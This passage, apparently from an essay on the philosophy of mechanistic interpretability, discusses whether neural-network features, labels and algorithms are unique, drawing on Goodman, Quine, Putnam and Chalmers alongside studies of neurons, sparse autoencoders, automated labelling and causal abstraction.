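Other realists think that a network's natural units are its neurons, which are already visible in the architecture. The nonlinear function in an MLP block makes the neurons a privileged basis. That status doesn't depend on sparsity or on anyone's interests, and its role is fairly close to the one physics played for Lewis. The old objection to this view was that most neurons don't seem to mean anything.

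Cammarata now thinks neurons were hard to interpret largely because of bad tools and bad architecture. In 2023, an OpenAI project Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, by its most generous measure. The recent estimate for a newer model is that roughly 90% have one main job. Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, the image model whose neurons first persuaded researchers that networks pack unrelated things together. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of them were.

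Superposition predicts that a smaller network should squeeze more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had broader concepts instead. A single neuron might respond to cars in general, while a larger network had neurons for particular cars. So within one of these networks, the researcher doesn't choose the level of detail.

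Some neurons are harder to judge. Cammarata describes one that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. You could count this as one job or two. Cammarata thinks the count matters much less than why these things share a neuron, which the neuron's training history explains. So a realist can accept some freedom in counting meanings and still claim that the neuron is a real unit.

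In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe each neuron, then used the descriptions to predict what the neurons would do. A language model that saw only a description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. New text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. In a companion article, they report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

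These results show that neurons are much better units than most researchers believed a few years ago, but not that neurons give a short description of what a model is doing. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

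Neurons and atoms can also be different divisions of the same layer. If a layer has more atoms than neurons, the neurons form a smaller dictionary, which Theorem 1 allows as long as some input requires at least twice as many neurons as atoms. Neurons would then give a shorter list of units, but atoms would give shorter descriptions. Arora and colleagues found, however, that neurons are as sparse as SAE latents. If the theorem's conditions hold, neurons should be clearly less sparse than the atoms, so either the layers in their study have no such larger set of atoms or the SAEs haven't found it.

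The two divisions may also belong to different parts of a network. The residual stream and the final embedding have no nonlinear function that singles out their axes, so the argument from architecture doesn't apply to them. Peng and colleagues tested their theory only on embeddings and suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

### Explanations already in the network

Hilary Putnam, who defended a single world against Goodman, also gave realists their best-known argument about science. Scientific theories predict new cases very accurately, which would be a miracle if the theories were nowhere near the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this argument twice in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They infer that a trained network's internal representations correspond at least roughly to things in the world, because the network also predicts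 new cases accurately. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as expected when someone intervenes on them, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from what the network is doing.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network already contains the explanation researchers are trying to recover. They call this the *ur-explanation*, the ideal account of how the network gets from input to output, in terms of the structure it has learned. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. They conclude that we should be realists about features and that the ur-explanation is unique.

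Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument for realism is better than their argument for uniqueness. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries, and Goodman would count both it and its successor as right. Even if success is a sign of approximate truth, two successful explanations might both be approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it gives the same intermediate activations as the network. Schemes A and B both give the right activations for every object, such as (+1, +1) for a red square, so they are equally faithful by this definition.

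Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it. People bring different concepts to a network. In their example, anyone who trains an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. People also need different levels of precision, since guaranteeing a network's safety takes more than making a crude change to its behaviour. This is consistent with a unique ur-explanation, because different people might need different descriptions of a single computation. But it's very close to Putnam's view of the three atoms, and a weak pluralist can accept it too.

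### Is sparsity a standard or a fact?

A pluralist can also accept everything that Peng and colleagues prove. Theorem 1 picks out one dictionary only because they compare dictionaries by size and description length. If every dictionary counted equally, there would be no unique answer, much as too many algorithms fit a network if researchers can translate between algorithm and network in any way they like. Perhaps one dictionary is best only by the standard the realist has chosen.

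The realist can answer that sparsity is a fact about the activations. Suppose that activations have three dimensions and that each one uses at most two features. They must then all lie on planes through zero. A finite number of planes fills no volume, so a point chosen at random would almost certainly miss them all. If every activation of a network did lie on such planes, this would be a striking fact about the network, and it would have been true before anyone trained an SAE. SAEs also don't find repeatable features in some networks, such as the untrained copy of GPT-2.

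This is a good answer to anyone who thinks sparsity is subjective, but it doesn't show that the sparsest dictionary is correct for every purpose. Two researchers can get different answers that are both objectively correct because they ask different questions. One who asks which units the nonlinear function acts on will get neurons, and one who asks for the shortest exact descriptions of the activations may get atoms.

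Sparsity in a real network is also likely to be a matter of degree. The recovery principle allows for errors in an SAE, but it assumes that the activations are exact sums of atoms. If the activations are only roughly sparse, several dictionaries might fit them equally well, and the theorems would give no basis for choosing between them.

The theorems also concern only the activations, not what later layers do with them. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason to think this omission matters. Researchers often steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, although many researchers expect a stronger vector to produce more of the same effect. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks when used separately,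 but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

These vectors don't refute Peng and colleagues. Hewitt optimised them to behave this way, so they may not be atoms, and adding them may produce activations that no real input produces. A realist might call them unnatural. Hewitt expects this reply, sees no reason to think SAE directions are more natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define the word formally. The atoms of Theorem 1 are a good candidate for that definition, and researchers could test it by adding the most stable SAE directions at different strengths. If one of those directions also had four unrelated effects, the activations might still have a unique sparse dictionary, but some of its features would have no single meaning.

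## What a feature stands for: labels, samples and grue

Two researchers can study the same unit and label it differently, one as "French text" and the other as something else, even though both labels fit every passage either has read. Whether both labels can be right depends on how the unit responds to all the other passages, and on whether anything besides passages could settle the question.

### How researchers make and score labels

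A large SAE has far more latents than people can examine, so language models now write most of the labels, often from the passages that activate a latent most strongly. To score a label, researchers give a second language model only the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict which passages activate the latent.

The label's score measures how good those predictions are. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, had two language models write labels and test each other's. Their score is the chance that the testing model rates a passage that activates the latent above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For randomly chosen latents, average scores across eight networks ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 when the non-activating passages were random text. They fell to between 0.64 and 0.71 when those passages activated a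 different latent with a similar direction. The labels evidently conveyed a general subject better than they conveyed what falls outside it, much as the label "law" would help you tell a court judgment from a recipe but not from a statute.

In five of the networks, the labels did worst on the latents that seemed to matter most. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing them harmed the network's predictions, and the labels for the top 100 scored only 0.47 to 0.67. A single direction accounted for more than 90% of the variance in these networks' activations, and each SAE had rebuilt it from a different and largely arbitrary set of latents. Better labels would probably not have helped much, because the problem was with the latents themselves.

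Some networks are also easier to label than others. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a limited number of neurons can be active at once. Labels predicted its neurons' activity with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing.

A label can score well even if it doesn't fit. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability researchers to assess the labels of 16,384 latents from the model Gemma 2 9B. They concluded that 45% to 51% of the latents had labels that fit. For most of the others, they attributed the poor fit to the latents themselves, which responded to passages with no common pattern. These percentages are rough, because each researcher gave a final verdict on only about a hundred latents and a not very reliable classifier extended the verdicts to the rest.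 But in a set of 233 latents that one team member checked more carefully, a rule based on scores alone classified 58% of the latents with no common pattern as well explained.

Labels can even score well when the network has learned nothing, as they did for Gerasimov and colleagues' untrained copy of GPT-2. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings the labels scored about as well as labels for trained models. The latents tended to respond to only one token or a few, and such simple behaviour is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of its usual codes for tokens, the scores fell almost to chance. A high score is therefore evidence that a label correctly describes when a unit is active, but it does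 not settle whether the unit stands for anything.

### The interpretability illusion

Researchers used to rely on much less evidence, often reading only the ten or so sentences that activated a neuron most and looking for a pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

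Any one of these sets would have convinced most readers. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets they read for neurons, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns. Random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens largely because BERT places similar sentences close together and gives each collection its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction in one collection will then tend to be close together, and so resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything.

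That result concerns one small model, and labelling has improved since. Kim and colleagues took examples from four levels of activation instead of only the top. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model proposes several hypotheses about a feature and tests them on the network. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of errors that such tests can catch. One latent had an existing label for web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. It responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another had the label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

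But every label still rests on some collection of text and may fail on the next one. In a case described in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature for refusing requests, but it failed to carry over to ordinary web text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) traces one classifier's failure on altered data to a latent that had the same fault. Features can also generalize better than expected. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, latents from an SAE trained only on text also worked on images. The original examples could not have shown what would happen in any of these cases.

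### Green, grue and French

Goodman had described a more general form of this difficulty in the 1950s. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. Choose a date in the future, and call a thing *grue* if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. If these emeralds support "All emeralds are green" simply because they all fit it, they give the same support to "All emeralds are grue", which implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

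Whether "grue" looks like an artificial word with a date in its definition depends on which words you start with. Let "bleen" cover blue things examined before the date and green things not examined before it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would see "green" as the word with a date in its definition, since they could define it as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

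Goodman calls a predicate *projectible* if we may rightly extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. He thinks "green" is projectible and "grue" isn't, mainly because of *entrenchment*, which is how often people have already extended a predicate this way. People have done so many times with "green" but never with "grue". Goodman also allows new predicates, since science could hardly progress without them.

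We can invent a label that works like "grue". Suppose a researcher runs a million passages through a network and finds that a unit is active on all the French ones and no others. Call a passage "Frerman" if it is in the researcher's collection and written in French, or outside the collection and written in German. "Frerman text" fits the unit's activity on the million passages just as well as "French text" does. If the passages used for scoring come from the same collection, as they often do, they give no reason to score one label above the other.

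The labels imply different results for German passages outside the collection, so the researcher can test them by running one through the network. If the unit is inactive, "Frerman" is wrong. But that passage then joins the examined collection, and a new version of "Frerman", defined by the larger collection, fits all the results. The researcher can rule out any particular rival of this sort, but never all of them.

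Goodman's riddle matters less for networks than for emeralds, because anyone with the weights can calculate a unit's activation for any passage. If the network limits the length of passages, the number of possible inputs is also finite, though astronomically large. So there is already a definite answer about which inputs activate the unit. The riddle makes that answer hard to learn, but it doesn't make "French" and "Frerman" equally accurate labels.

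We also have a better reason than habit to base predictions on "French". The network receives the words of a passage but no information about which passages a researcher will later collect, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the unit behaved as "Frerman" predicts. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes a related complaint about grue, that we shouldn't be surprised when our predictions go wrong if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world".

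Goodman could ask how we know which way the grain runs, except through earlier inferences that used our familiar words. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) identifies projectible statements with the models that scientists consider the state of the art. This seems promising for emeralds, because mineralogists know what makes them green, but researchers have no comparably good theory of what training puts into a network.

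Some labels with strange exceptions are also plausible. A network can't detect whether a text is in a researcher's collection, but it can detect the formatting that marks a text as a chat. The label "refusals in chats, and something else on web pages" sounds a lot like "grue", but it may have been more accurate than "refusal" for the feature that failed on web text.

### What the top examples are a sample of

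In *Ways of Worldmaking*, Goodman describes a Mrs Tricias who picks a fabric from a book of swatches and orders enough to cover a chair and a sofa. She insists that it be exactly like the sample. The shop delivers several hundred pieces, each two inches by three, with zigzag edges. The swatch was a sample of colour, texture and weave, but not of size or shape. You can't find this out by inspecting the swatch more closely, because which properties a swatch samples depends on how people use swatches.

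The same problem arises with the passages that activate a unit most strongly. If the top twenty are all in French, they may also all be from web pages and about food. A researcher who labels the unit "French text" treats them as a sample of French, not of web pages or writing about food. The top examples for neuron 221 looked like a sample of what the neuron responds to, but they were also a sample of Quora questions.

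Once the researcher has decided which properties matter, the sample must also be fair. Goodman uses the example of a barrel of mixed grass seed. A sample from it is fair in one sense if it contains each kind of seed in the same proportion as the barrel. Usually we can't check this, so we settle for a sample that is fair in a second sense, because we drew it fairly, by stirring the barrel thoroughly and taking seed from various levels.

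Reading only the top-activating passages gives a biased sample of what activates a unit. Kim and colleagues sampled more widely by dividing the passages into four levels of activation and taking five from each. Researchers also need passages that don't activate the unit, because otherwise they can't tell when a label is too broad. The label "web development" may well have fit all the Dart code, but it would be too broad because most writing about web development isn't Dart code.

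The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can still be a fair sample. A neuron's immediate contribution to the rest of the network is proportional to its activation, so these passages are a reasonable sample of the occasions when it contributes most, though a poor sample of everything that activates it. Someone who wants to know what a neuron mainly does could therefore be right to choose different examples from someone who wants to find every passage that activates it.

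Careful sampling doesn't help if the text being sampled lacks the concept a feature responds to. *FADE* (2025) attributes some bad labels to missing concepts of this kind. In one case a feature responded to new lines, but the researchers had removed them when preparing the text, so nobody could have found the right label from the examples.

The text that a language model might receive is more like the sea than a barrel, since nobody knows the overall mixture. Goodman says that in such cases a sample's fairness depends on good practice, which people revise when its predictions fail too often. One test is whether separate samples agree. Bolukbasi and colleagues' four collections disagreed, which was a good reason to stop relying on a single one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) applies a similar test to features that indicate whether a question is answerable. It reports good features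 for individual domains, but they carried over unevenly to other datasets.

### Labels that agree on every input

Even a label that is right about every possible input can have rivals. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also refer to attached parts of a rabbit or to a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present wherever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because nobody can point to a rabbit without pointing to part of one. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one doesn't help either, because the linguist would first have to translate the word for "same", and could adjust that translation to suit any of the three. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

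If a unit in an image network is active on exactly the pictures that contain rabbits, no picture will show whether to label it "rabbit" or "attached rabbit parts". The small network that sorts coloured shapes receives only red or blue inputs, so a unit active on exactly the red ones could be labelled "red" or "not blue". If the network could also accept a green square, we could run one and see which label fits. But if the input encodes colour only as a number that must be +1 or −1, green inputs are impossible, and no test of what activates the unit can separate the labels.

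Labels that match on all the usual inputs may still differ on unusual ones. "Paris" and "the capital of France" refer to the same city, and a unit that represents either one might be active on the same news reports. To find out which label fits, a researcher could test the unit on a story in which the French government moves to Lyon. It is worth trying hard to think of such an input before deciding that the choice between two labels is arbitrary.

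When no input distinguishes "red" from "not blue", both labels accurately describe what activates the unit, and both give the same predictions about every activation. This is a very mild form of weak pluralism, and it shouldn't worry anyone who only wants to know when the unit will be active. But people often also want a label to tell them what the unit represents, and whether it sometimes represents it wrongly.

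### Horses, and cows at night

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between a philosopher and an AI alignment researcher, explains why error is a problem for the view that a state represents whatever activates it. Suppose you see a cow through the window at night and think it's a horse. The cow has activated the brain state that is normally active when you see a horse. On this view, that state represents "horse, or cow at night", so you haven't made a mistake, because the thing outside *is* a horse or a cow at night. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

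The usual method of scoring labels gives the highest score to a label that covers everything that activates the unit, including a cow that the network misclassifies as a horse. Researchers might then conclude that the unit has two meanings, when it really represents horses and the network sometimes makes errors.

The philosopher in the dialogue describes a reply from Ruth Millikan, who bases content on function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even when a heart fails to do it. In the same way, if training favoured a unit because it was active when horses were present, its function is to represent horses, and it malfunctions when a cow activates it.

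This rules out many labels. It lets us say that a unit represents horses even though a few cows activate it. It also implies that the units of a network with random weights represent nothing, however well their labels predict when they activate, because nobody trained the network. That seems right about Heap and colleagues' experiment.

But training can only favour a unit for what it does on the training data. Suppose "Frerman" means French inside the training data and German outside it. During training, being active on French text and being active on Frerman text had the same effects, so we can't tell from the training history which of them training favoured. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar objection using frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small dark things that move. Where frogs evolved, those things were mostly flies, so it is hard to say whether natural selection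 favoured detecting flies or detecting small dark moving things.

The same goes for the cow. If the training data contained many cows at night, and confusing them with horses made the network's predictions worse, then training worked against the confusion and we can fairly call it an error. If the data contained none, the training history doesn't settle whether the confusion is an error. But people most want to know about errors on inputs unlike the training data. It is also hard to say what counts as a malfunction in a language model, which is trained to predict text. As the philosopher points out, a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next words very well.

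A commenter on the dialogue would look at the network's later predictions instead. If the horse unit is active and the network confidently predicts that torchlight will reveal a horse, it has mistaken the cow for a horse. If it predicts brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the unit may just mean "horse, or cow at night". You could try this on a language model by writing a story about a large animal behind a dark fence and, when the unit becomes active, checking whether the model predicts that the animal will neigh or moo.

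This test is more practical than the history of training, because researchers can run it on new inputs. It can also distinguish labels that imply the same activations for a unit but different effects on the output. But it can't distinguish "red" from "not blue" when the network's only job is to sort shapes by colour, because the later layer's output is the same under either label.

Labels are harder to exchange when a concept has to fit with several others. Hänni, writing for a team of alignment researchers, suggests finding a concept in a network by its role, which means writing down how the concept should behave and then searching for a feature that behaves that way. For truth, two conditions are that a statement and its negation should get opposite values and that one of them should get a high value. Earlier researchers used these conditions to find a feature that correlated fairly well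 with the truth.

But reversing the sign of every value gives a feature for falsehood that meets both conditions equally well. Adding a condition for "and" can separate the two, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true but false if either part is false. Each new condition excludes some rival labels, though Hänni expects that some convoluted meanings will always fit. Hänni also considers using the rules for expected utility to find what a network values, but points out that the expected value of any random quantity obeys the same rules.

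We may not need a complete theory of content to use labels well. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that philosophers should ask what talk of representation does for neuroscience before they try to define representation. The Antikythera mechanism is an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon. Historians describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This description gives them a model of how the part moves, which they can check against the gears. They don't first have to settle whether a piece of bronze can represent the moon in a rigorous philosophical sense.

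On this approach, "red" and "not blue" are both good labels if they lead to the same accurate model of the network. Other disputes over labels are still real. For example, neuroscientists have debated whether certain brain cells represent an animal's location or the direction it intends to move. An experiment could favour one answer, because an animal can intend to move in different directions from the same place.

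### Are our categories the network's?

Goodman would choose "French" over "Frerman" because it is better entrenched, and he would call the inference to "Frerman" wrong even if its predictions came true. But people entrenched the word "French" by talking to one another, not by describing the insides of neural networks. A category that works very well in conversation could therefore be a poor way to describe what is inside a network.

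*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) had already connected Goodman's riddle with the features that image networks detect. Quine thought our entrenched categories work because evolution shaped us to notice the similarities that helped our ancestors survive, such as the similarity between green things. Buckner replies that other predicates might be just as projectible even though we don't notice them.

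The evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network. In one case, a change too small for people to see made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained only on such images could classify ordinary new photographs well. When they removed the responsible patterns from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. So the patterns were useful for prediction, although people can't see or name them.

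Buckner warns that some of these patterns may be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph. They may also be less alien than they seem. In another experiment Buckner discusses, people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and they did better than chance for most of the images. Buckner was writing about what networks detect, not how researchers label units. But if a unit responds to a pattern that nobody can see, a label in everyday words will probably be wrong.

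Entrenchment is more likely to work for language models, because they learn from what people write. If writers often distinguish French from German, a network that does the same will predict their text better. Abstract categories can be useful too. The study of Claude 3 Sonnet found a latent for security vulnerabilities that responded both to general discussion of them and to examples in code, much as a programmer would use the term for both.

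But some units have boundaries that nobody would choose. One of Kim and colleagues' experts found a latent that responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which has its own latent. This looks like another case of absorption, so the SAE, not Gemma, may be at fault. Either way, a researcher who trusted entrenchment would leave out the exception and wrongly expect the latent to respond to "state", a very common word.

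Automated labelling could make this sort of mistake more likely. The language models that write labels also learned from human text, so they will probably favour familiar categories. Kim and colleagues had three models label each latent and treated agreement as a sign of reliability, but they acknowledge that the models may agree because they share a bias. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trained a language model on existing labels to write new ones from a latent's direction, without seeing any examples of what activates it. It then scored the new labels by their agreement with existing ones. Entrenchment comes from frequent use, not success, so a mistaken category could become entrenched this way without ever helping anyone predict anything.

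Researchers can still sensibly start with familiar words, as long as they then test them. English has no word for words that begin with "sta" other than "state", but anyone who studies that latent can invent one. The new word will deserve to become entrenched if researchers can keep using it to predict what the latent does.

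## When many algorithms fit one network

Researchers usually study a feature to learn what part it plays in a larger process. A full explanation of a network identifies an algorithm (the steps that lead from input to output) and locates each step in the network. People who agree on the units and the labels can still disagree about the algorithm.

### Three readings of two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen. XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The following network computes it with two neurons, p and q:

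p = 2x₁ + x₂, q = ReLU(7x₁ + 8x₂ − 6), output = 3p − q

A positive output counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | p | q | 3p − q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

To describe this network as a set of logic gates, you have to decide which values of p and q count as "on". You could do it in at least three ways:

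- Count p as on from 1 upwards and q as on only at 9. Then p is OR (at least one input is 1), q is AND (both are), and the network's rule is "at least one but not both".
- Count both as on from 2 upwards. Then p copies x₁, q copies x₂, and the rule is "the copies differ".
- Count p as on only at 3 and q as on from 1 upwards. The rule is "at least one but not both" again, but now p is AND and q is OR.

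All three readings give the right answer for all four inputs, but they predict different results when someone changes a value inside the network. If the network runs on (0, 0) with p set to 1, its value on (0, 1), the output becomes 3 × 1 − 0 = 3, which counts as 1. Only the reading with p as OR predicts this. On the other two, p = 1 still counts as off, so the answer should stay at 0. The reading with p as OR also predicts the result of every other swap between two inputs.

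Researchers call such a swap an *interchange intervention* (the earlier swap between the prompts about France and Italy was another). To test an algorithm, they make the corresponding swap in it too and compare the outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs agree. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general condition, which we can write as

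τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. You should get the same result whether you intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

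In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it for every explanation they could find.

In one search, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that links inputs to outputs. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

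In the other search, the researchers started with algorithms. They listed 56 logical formulas for XOR, picked two, and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to each formula's intermediate steps. Both formulas fitted the network with an IIA of 100%. The researchers found 159 such mappings across the two formulas, even after discarding any mapping that a broader one included.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

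By contrast, when networks with three neurons per layer were trained to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network trained on more tasks should have fewer spare parts.

These counts aren't equally good evidence for pluralism. Only the 159 mappings had to pass interchange interventions. The 45,000 readings had to be consistent with the activations on the XOR data, and the hand-made network shows that a consistent reading can still fail when someone swaps a value.

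The 85 circuits also needn't contradict one another, just as two staircases can each be enough to get you to a building's roof. Two circuits conflict only if someone claims each is the way the intact network computes XOR. Running a circuit by itself doesn't test that claim, because the rest of the network normally runs too. But this doesn't resolve the apparent conflict among the 159 mappings, which include two different algorithms that both pass the field's standard causal test.

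### Any algorithm, any network

So far each step of the algorithm has had its own neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually first translate the network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The function that does this is called an *alignment map*. It must be reversible so that researchers can make a swap among the translated variables and then translate back. Converting scheme A into scheme B is a simple example.

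Most researchers use only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the map could be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer has a different activation for each input, so no information about the input disappears on the way.
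- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Because of the last condition, the theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it doesn't imply that a chess-playing network is also computing a payroll. But it applies equally to all the algorithms that do give those answers.

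Roughly, an unrestricted map can work like an enormous lookup table. Each input has its own activation, which identifies it in a swap, so the map can make the swap produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The network needs only distinct activations for different inputs and some way to reach each output. Sutter and colleagues describe this kind of lookup as a form of extreme overfitting.

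They then tested whether anyone could find such maps in practice. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to detect when the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network does the computation. The difference vanished with non-linear maps, some of which reached an IIA of over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. One algorithm, which copied the first item and did everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that this was because the map was too small, not because the network lacked the information.

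The most striking results came from Pythia language models completing sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and answers to match. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm with models of every size, including two that never learn the task. The alignment was perfect at every size when the models had random weights, and for the two smallest models it was worse after training than before. The largest model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 steps of training, but an eight-layer map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from the start.

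A model with random weights isn't following a rule about the order of names. Sutter and colleagues had trained the map, itself a neural network, to produce the algorithm's answers, so the map had evidently learned to do the task.

The theorem gives pluralists many versions but no way to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Pluralism needs that distinction, which is why Goodman insisted that symbols put together at random make no world. If every algorithm for a task is right about every network that performs it, you learn nothing about a network by hearing that a particular algorithm is right. The theorem also leaves realists without a unique answer, so both sides have to explain why some alignment maps don't count.

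### Rocks, walls and word processors

Philosophers faced a similar problem in 1988, when Hilary Putnam argued that a rock runs every program of a certain simple kind, as Chalmers explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). For example, a program might alternate between states A and B while a rock sits still from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from outside keep altering it slightly. We can label the conditions it passes through in those seven minutes s₁ to s₇. If we define "A" as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and "B" as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock has gone through ABABABA, as the program requires.

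In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If the surroundings had been a little different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a condition that isn't on Putnam's list, so it has matched only one run of the program. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) replies with the more limited claim that, over a finite period, every open physical system implements the trace of a program as it runs. That claim is little help with neural networks, because people who explain a network usually want to know what it will do with inputs it hasn't yet received.

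Chalmers also found that requiring a mapping to hold for inputs the machine could have received doesn't by itself exclude bogus cases. Imagine a machine that always outputs 0, keeps a record of every input, and has a dial with as many positions as we like. Because of the record, the machine is in a different state after every sequence of inputs, so we can pair each state with the state that a more complicated program would have reached. That program might test whether each input is prime and then output 0 either way. Under this pairing, the machine counts as running the prime test, and would have done so whatever the inputs had been. The record keeps the machine's states distinct, just as Sutter and colleagues' condition that every input has its own activation keeps a network's activations distinct.

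Chalmers's remedy was to require that different parts of a program's state correspond to different physical regions, which can vary independently. A machine could still meet this requirement without really running the program, but it would have to grow several times larger at every step and would soon be larger than the universe. Chalmers noted that the remedy fails if the value of each part can depend on the whole system through an arbitrary mapping. An unrestricted alignment map allows this, since each translated variable can depend on every neuron in the layer.

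Interpretability researchers can't simply adopt Chalmers's rule, though. Geiger and colleagues report an earlier study of a network that had learned the task of comparing two pairs. Nobody could match the obvious algorithm to separate groups of neurons, but it fitted well once the researchers had rotated the activation space. A rule that forbids all mixing of neurons would reject this result along with the bogus ones. (Chalmers himself suspected that the rule was too strict.)

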